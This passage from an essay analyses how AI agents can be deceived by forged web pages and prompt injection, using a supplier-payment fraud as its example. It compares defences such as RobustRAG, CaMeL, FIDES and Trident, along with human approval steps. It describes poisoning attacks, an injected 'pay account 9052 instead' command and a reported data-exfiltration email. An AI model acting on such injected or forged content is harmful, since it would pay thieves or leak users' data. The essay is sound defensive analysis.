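The guarantee is easiest to see for a multiple-choice question, where the software can simply count votes. Suppose the honest passages give v₁ votes to the leading answer and v₂ to the next, and the attacker can add k′ passages. If

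v₁ − v₂ > k′

the attacker can't change the winner, whatever the false passages contain. For open questions, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords that could survive an attack and check the answer each would produce. They certify a question only if all of those answers are right.

With the small model Mistral 7B and one forged passage in ten, RobustRAG certified 38% of the questions in the RealtimeQA set. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, against 69% for the ordinary system. Attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against some ordinary systems succeeded at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. Its answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

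A certified question meets the condition of safety for the question, with the nearby possibilities specified in advance as all the ways an attacker could add up to k′ passages. These include attacks by someone who knows exactly how the system works. Philosophers disagree about which possibilities count as near. Xiang and colleagues set the range by choosing k′, so the strength of the guarantee depends on that choice. There is no guarantee when half the passages are false, though Xiang and colleagues point out that people couldn't answer from such passages either.

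The payment case is hard for RobustRAG because few honest pages state a supplier's account number. In the main question-answering tests, RobustRAG kept a keyword if it appeared in at least a fifth of the informative answers or in three of them, whichever was fewer. If only the supplier's page gives a number, RobustRAG keeps 4417. If a thief adds one page giving 9052, both numbers survive and the model has to choose between them. In the crowded version, the supplier's page and nine forgeries each give a different number. The threshold is then two, so no number survives and the agent should report that it has no answer. It fails adherence but avoids a false belief. If one thief instead puts 9052 on all nine forgeries, only 9052 survives.

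Later systems look for agreement in other ways. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately, tests every pair of answers for contradiction, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a forgery getting through becomes tiny as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are forged and the contradiction test rarely fails.

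Shen and colleagues favour high-ranked documents because search engines have spent two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. But a thief who wants 20,000 pounds will work hard to reach the top. In the crowded version, every page contradicts every other, so the largest consistent set is a single page and their system picks the first result, whereas RobustRAG would have declined to answer.

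*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of passages and needs more than half of the combinations to be free of forgeries. Ten passages make 45 pairs. Two forged passages leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21, which is too few. In one test with a fifth of the passages forged, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. At 5 pounds a page, an attacker could afford to forge many more passages, although Tan and colleagues think this would cost too much.

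*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage shifts the internal state of a separate model, and discards passages whose effect differs from the majority's. In one test, this cut successful attacks from 38% to 3% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 78% to 71%. It took about a second per question, compared with half a second with no defence and about three seconds for RobustRAG. Quan and colleagues suggest that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that an attacker can't erase. A simpler explanation is that the forgeries stood out because they were outnumbered. A model couldn't tell from the wording of two pages that 4417 is right and 9052 is wrong. When Quan and colleagues forged five of the ten passages, accuracy on the same questions fell to 31%.

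Filters can also discard the evidence an agent needs. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested a defence called TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which models could answer only from the documents. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

Another approach gives some sources more weight than others. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a system that considers a source's authority when retrieving documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), weighting votes by estimated reliability made no real difference against one adversary, but against seven it gave 55% accuracy, compared with 31% for a simple majority vote. Weighting sources protects an agent from new sites with no record, but as Schlichtkrull notes, some fraudsters build a good reputation before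 they use it to steal.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use one model to plan and another to read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. In CaMeL, the payment would work like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches for the supplier, opens a page, extracts the account number and pays that account.
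2. The software runs the program and stores the page in a variable, which the planning model can't read.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and extracts the number.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the company's policy allows that use of it.

If the page contains the command "pay account 9052 instead", the separation keeps it from having any effect, because the program is already written. But if the page gives 9052 as the supplier's account, the second model will extract that number, and the program will pay it unless the policy forbids payments to accounts taken from web pages. Such a policy also blocks the payment when the number on the page is correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) counts it as an advantage that the policy check needs no access to the model's internals.

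*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. FIDES blocks consequential actions that untrusted data may have influenced. The planner can still learn from text hidden from it by having a second model answer narrow questions about that text. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in a standard benchmark.

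These designs enforce something like Hawthorne and Stanley's norm, since the software controls which claims the agent may use as reasons for a payment. But it filters claims by origin, so it will block a true number from an untrusted source, even if the agent knows it, and allow a false one from a trusted database.

*Trident* uses a running example similar to the payment case. A manager forwards a caterer's email to an agent, which has to handle the email's requests. An attacker has added a line saying the caterer's bank details have changed. One model plans without reading the email, a second reads it but has no permissions, and a third writes rules for the task before any model reads the email. An ordinary program checks everything the models produce. The administrator allows payments only to accounts in the company's supplier records, up to 5,000 dollars each. The email can affect which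 supplier on file the agent pays, but it can't add a new account.

*Trident* also measures how much the email can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among three suppliers carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If β is the limit on answers and σ the limit on reports of success or failure, an attacker can bring about at most

2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, with everything else fixed. The proof is correct, but the limit allows a great deal. The median run in the tests used at least 24 bits, enough for more than 16 million courses of action. The protection in those tests came from hiding the text, restricting the actions and having a user review the exceptions.

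*Trident* compares the designs on 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to read untrusted content before it can settle on a plan. These are the results with GPT-4.1 under attack:

| Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks if the user approves everything | Approval requests per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | None | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | None | $0.063 |
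| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | None | $0.032 |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 | $0.038 |
| *Trident* | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 | $0.102 |

CaMeL completed few tasks because its planner has to write the program before it has access to the request in the email. In 574 of its 1,215 runs, which included runs with and without attacks, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker. The tests deliberately used older models because the newest ones resist most of these attacks without help.

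No attack on these tasks succeeded against *Trident* if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but real users may be less careful. When every run was under attack, about 7% of the requests showed the attacker's action. If attackers targeted one run in 1,000, and each of the other runs produced as many requests, about one request in 14,000 would be malicious. Few people would still read closely after so many harmless requests, a problem Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

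### Labels that follow the data

An agent that finds 9052 in its notes needs to know that the number came from a stranger's web page. A label can preserve this if the software copies the label along with the number.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, ranks sources in four levels: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. The channel a text arrives on determines its level, whatever the text claims about itself. If the agent combines two pieces of information, a and b, the result takes the lower level:

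level(a combined with b) = min(level(a), level(b))

Only a separate authorisation, which can't be forged through text, can raise a level. This prevents the laundering that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. If a second model processes the forged page and labels the number genuine, that label ranks no higher than the page.

In Shkolnikov's system, the model also rewrites untrusted text as plain statements of fact, leaving out commands. This and related measures raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when attackers adapted, while the quality of ordinary answers fell by about 4%. A false claim about an account number is already a plain statement of fact, so the rewriting doesn't remove it. But the agent has learned only that the claim appears on the page, and the system usually attributes such claims to their source. An accountant would then read "according to a web source,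 the account ends in 9052".

Other designs apply the same idea more widely. *Flowsh* (2026) checks labels before each tool call, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) attaches them to memories, retrieved documents and tool outputs. *Trident* treats anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), each piece of data carries a label listing the sources that influenced it. A helper agent that reads an untrusted page keeps its tools, but the software then restricts how it can use them.

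Labelling a report with the name of its source is more useful than marking it only "trusted" or "untrusted". Suppose two helper agents each report 9052. If both reports name the same website, the main agent can tell that it has one source, but if both are marked only "untrusted", it can't tell whether it has one or two. Engineers who only want to block dangerous actions don't need the names. Schlögl and Schmid's result about separate chains of messages gives a reason to keep them anyway, because an agent can't count independent sources without knowing where each report came from.

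The main drawback of labels is that they spread. After an agent reads one web page, all its later decisions may count as untrusted, and the policy may then allow it to do almost nothing. *Trident* avoids this by limiting how much information from untrusted text reaches the planner, so it doesn't have to label each of the planner's later decisions.

### Fact-checking and source criticism

Labels record where a claim came from but not whether it is true. Schlichtkrull proposes that agents investigate this themselves, using methods from automated fact-checking, which tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers:

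1. The agent chooses which claims to check, considering how much is at stake and how doubtful they are.
2. It looks for evidence elsewhere, including existing fact-checks.
3. It investigates whether the source is trustworthy.
4. It decides whether to believe the claim, following a settled rule for missing or conflicting evidence.
5. It explains the decision to the user.

Schlichtkrull tested how much such evidence would help. The study gave each of nineteen models 60 deceptive documents, on subjects such as finance, charity and health, to include in or leave out of a summary for a user. On average, the models included 88.6%. For each document, Schlichtkrull also prepared a sentence refuting it and a critical description of its source.

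| Model | No help | With the refutation | With the source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for all 19 models. This fits Fricker's view that a listener should assess the speaker, although the warnings may simply have been more strongly worded. The experiment shows that models often accept a correct fact-check when given one, but not that they could produce one. All 60 documents were deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Measuring adherence would have required honest documents too.

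According to Schlichtkrull, the best automated systems correctly judge 60% to 65% of real-world claims. If a system were right 65% of the time about both genuine and forged account numbers, an agent that relied on it would refuse to pay 35% of honest suppliers and would still pay 35% of thieves. Account numbers would probably be harder to check than most claims, since fact-checkers don't publish articles about them. A thief can also plant false evidence where the system will look. Schlichtkrull recognises that fraudsters often impersonate trustworthy organisations and that fact-checking handles this badly. He advises caution about letting agents make payments even with these protections.

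The extra searches also take time and money. Journalists, the most common intended users of automated fact-checking, often give cost as a reason for not adopting it. The first step matters because an agent that checked every opening time as carefully as an account number would be too slow to use.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some deceptions will succeed. It describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which an email claimed that an assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employees' details and submit them to an outside system. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that a filter would struggle to catch such an email because it would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary information.

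OpenAI compares an agent to an employee who can give refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the employee, so the company limits the refunds. An attacker likewise needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that could do harm, and the developer can restrict the action. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, software can show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transfer. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks this stops or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

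This approach reduces the harm a false belief can do, so the agent can reasonably act on weaker evidence. It doesn't make the agent's beliefs safer, more sensitive or better justified. When a theft costs 20,000 pounds and holding the payment costs 50, paying unchecked is cheaper than holding only if the chance of forgery is below 0.25%. Suppose the company delays payments to new accounts by two days and discovers three-quarters of thefts in time to cancel them. The average loss per theft falls to 5,000 pounds and the limit rises to 1%, but every honest new supplier waits two more days to be paid.

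A spending limit is less useful here because an agent that can pay only 500 pounds on its own authority can't pay the invoice without a person's approval. *Trident* can restrict the number of payments as well as their size, but each company's limits protect only that company, so a thief could still take three dollars from each of many companies.

Limits on actions also don't cover what the agent tells people. If it reports that the supplier's account ends in 9052, and an accountant types that number into the bank's website, the theft succeeds without the agent paying anyone.

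### A combined design for the payment case

A company could combine these methods as follows:

1. The agent looks for the supplier in the company's payment records. If they contain an account that someone has already confirmed, it pays that account, within a limit.
2. If there is no confirmed account, or the supplier has asked to change it, the agent treats the account as new. It may search for the number, but the software labels the result with the website's name and won't allow a payment to it.
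3. An employee telephones the supplier on the number in the signed contract and asks for the account number.
4. A second employee sees the number, who gave it, when, and any conflict with what the agent found, and approves or rejects the new account.
5. The software adds the approved number to the records with its date and source, and the agent pays.

In step 3, the employee should ask the supplier to read out the account number, not to confirm the one the agent found. Suppose a call to confirm a number catches only 90% of forgeries because busy people sometimes agree to whatever the caller reads out. In the crowded version, where 90% of the pages are forged, the company would still have a 9% chance of paying a thief (0.9 × 0.1). If the supplier reads out the number, the forged pages no longer matter. The remaining danger is that a thief controls the telephone line or the person who answers.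 Let c be the chance of that. With a 5 pound call, the expected cost is

5 + 20,000c

which is less than the 50 pounds for holding the payment as long as c is below 0.225%.

To provide safety for the question, a verification step should lead the company to the right number whatever the agent had found. Engineers might not otherwise design it this way, because the natural approach is to pass the number along and ask for a yes or no, which only tests a claim.

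The table shows how the new method changes the earlier verdicts, assuming that nobody could easily have corrupted the call. "Before" describes an agent that trusts the page it opens. The last column lists the positions whose conditions the agent clearly meets now but did not clearly meet before.

| Version | Before | With the combined design | Positions that change to yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier | Fricker |
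| Crowded | Pays a thief nine times in ten | Pays the supplier | Nozick, safety for the question, process reliabilism, Sosa, Pritchard, Fricker, Lackey, existence of fakes, Harris |
| Near miss | Pays the supplier because the index missed a page | Pays the supplier | Nozick, safety for the question, Pritchard, Fricker, Harris |
| Idle attacker | Pays the supplier | Pays the supplier | Fricker |
| Forged but true | Pays the supplier until the thief swaps the number | Pays the supplier | Sosa, Pritchard, Fricker, Lackey, existence of fakes, Harris |

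Whether the agent knows in the near-miss case no longer depends on how we measure closeness, because it makes no difference whether the search engine indexed the forged page. According to the sceptic and the ability view, the agent still doesn't know in any version, because someone could fake even the call.

This design makes the payment records, rather than the web, the most valuable target. An attacker who changes 4417 to 9052 in those records will receive every later payment, and the agent will have no reason to object. The company therefore has to ask the same questions about its records that Harris asks about any environment: who could put a fake into it, who would want to, and who would remove it. An employee who can both edit the records and approve the change is a greater danger than forged web pages.

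The cost depends on how often invoices involve new or changed accounts. If the company pays 10,000 invoices a year and 200 involve such accounts, calling about those 200 costs 1,000 pounds, while calling about every invoice would cost 50,000 pounds. If 10 of the 200 suppliers can't be reached in time, holding their invoices costs another 500 pounds. The second employee also needs time to review each account, but confirmation fatigue should be a much smaller problem with 200 requests a year than with thousands.

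Most of this design comes from accounting practice rather than epistemology. Long before companies had AI agents, accountants phoned suppliers to check changed bank details and asked a colleague to approve the new ones. Calling the phone call a sensitive method, or a suspicious web address a defeater, renames these practices without improving them. The distinction between sensitivity and adherence is more useful because it is a reminder to test the design with real changes of bank as well as forgeries.
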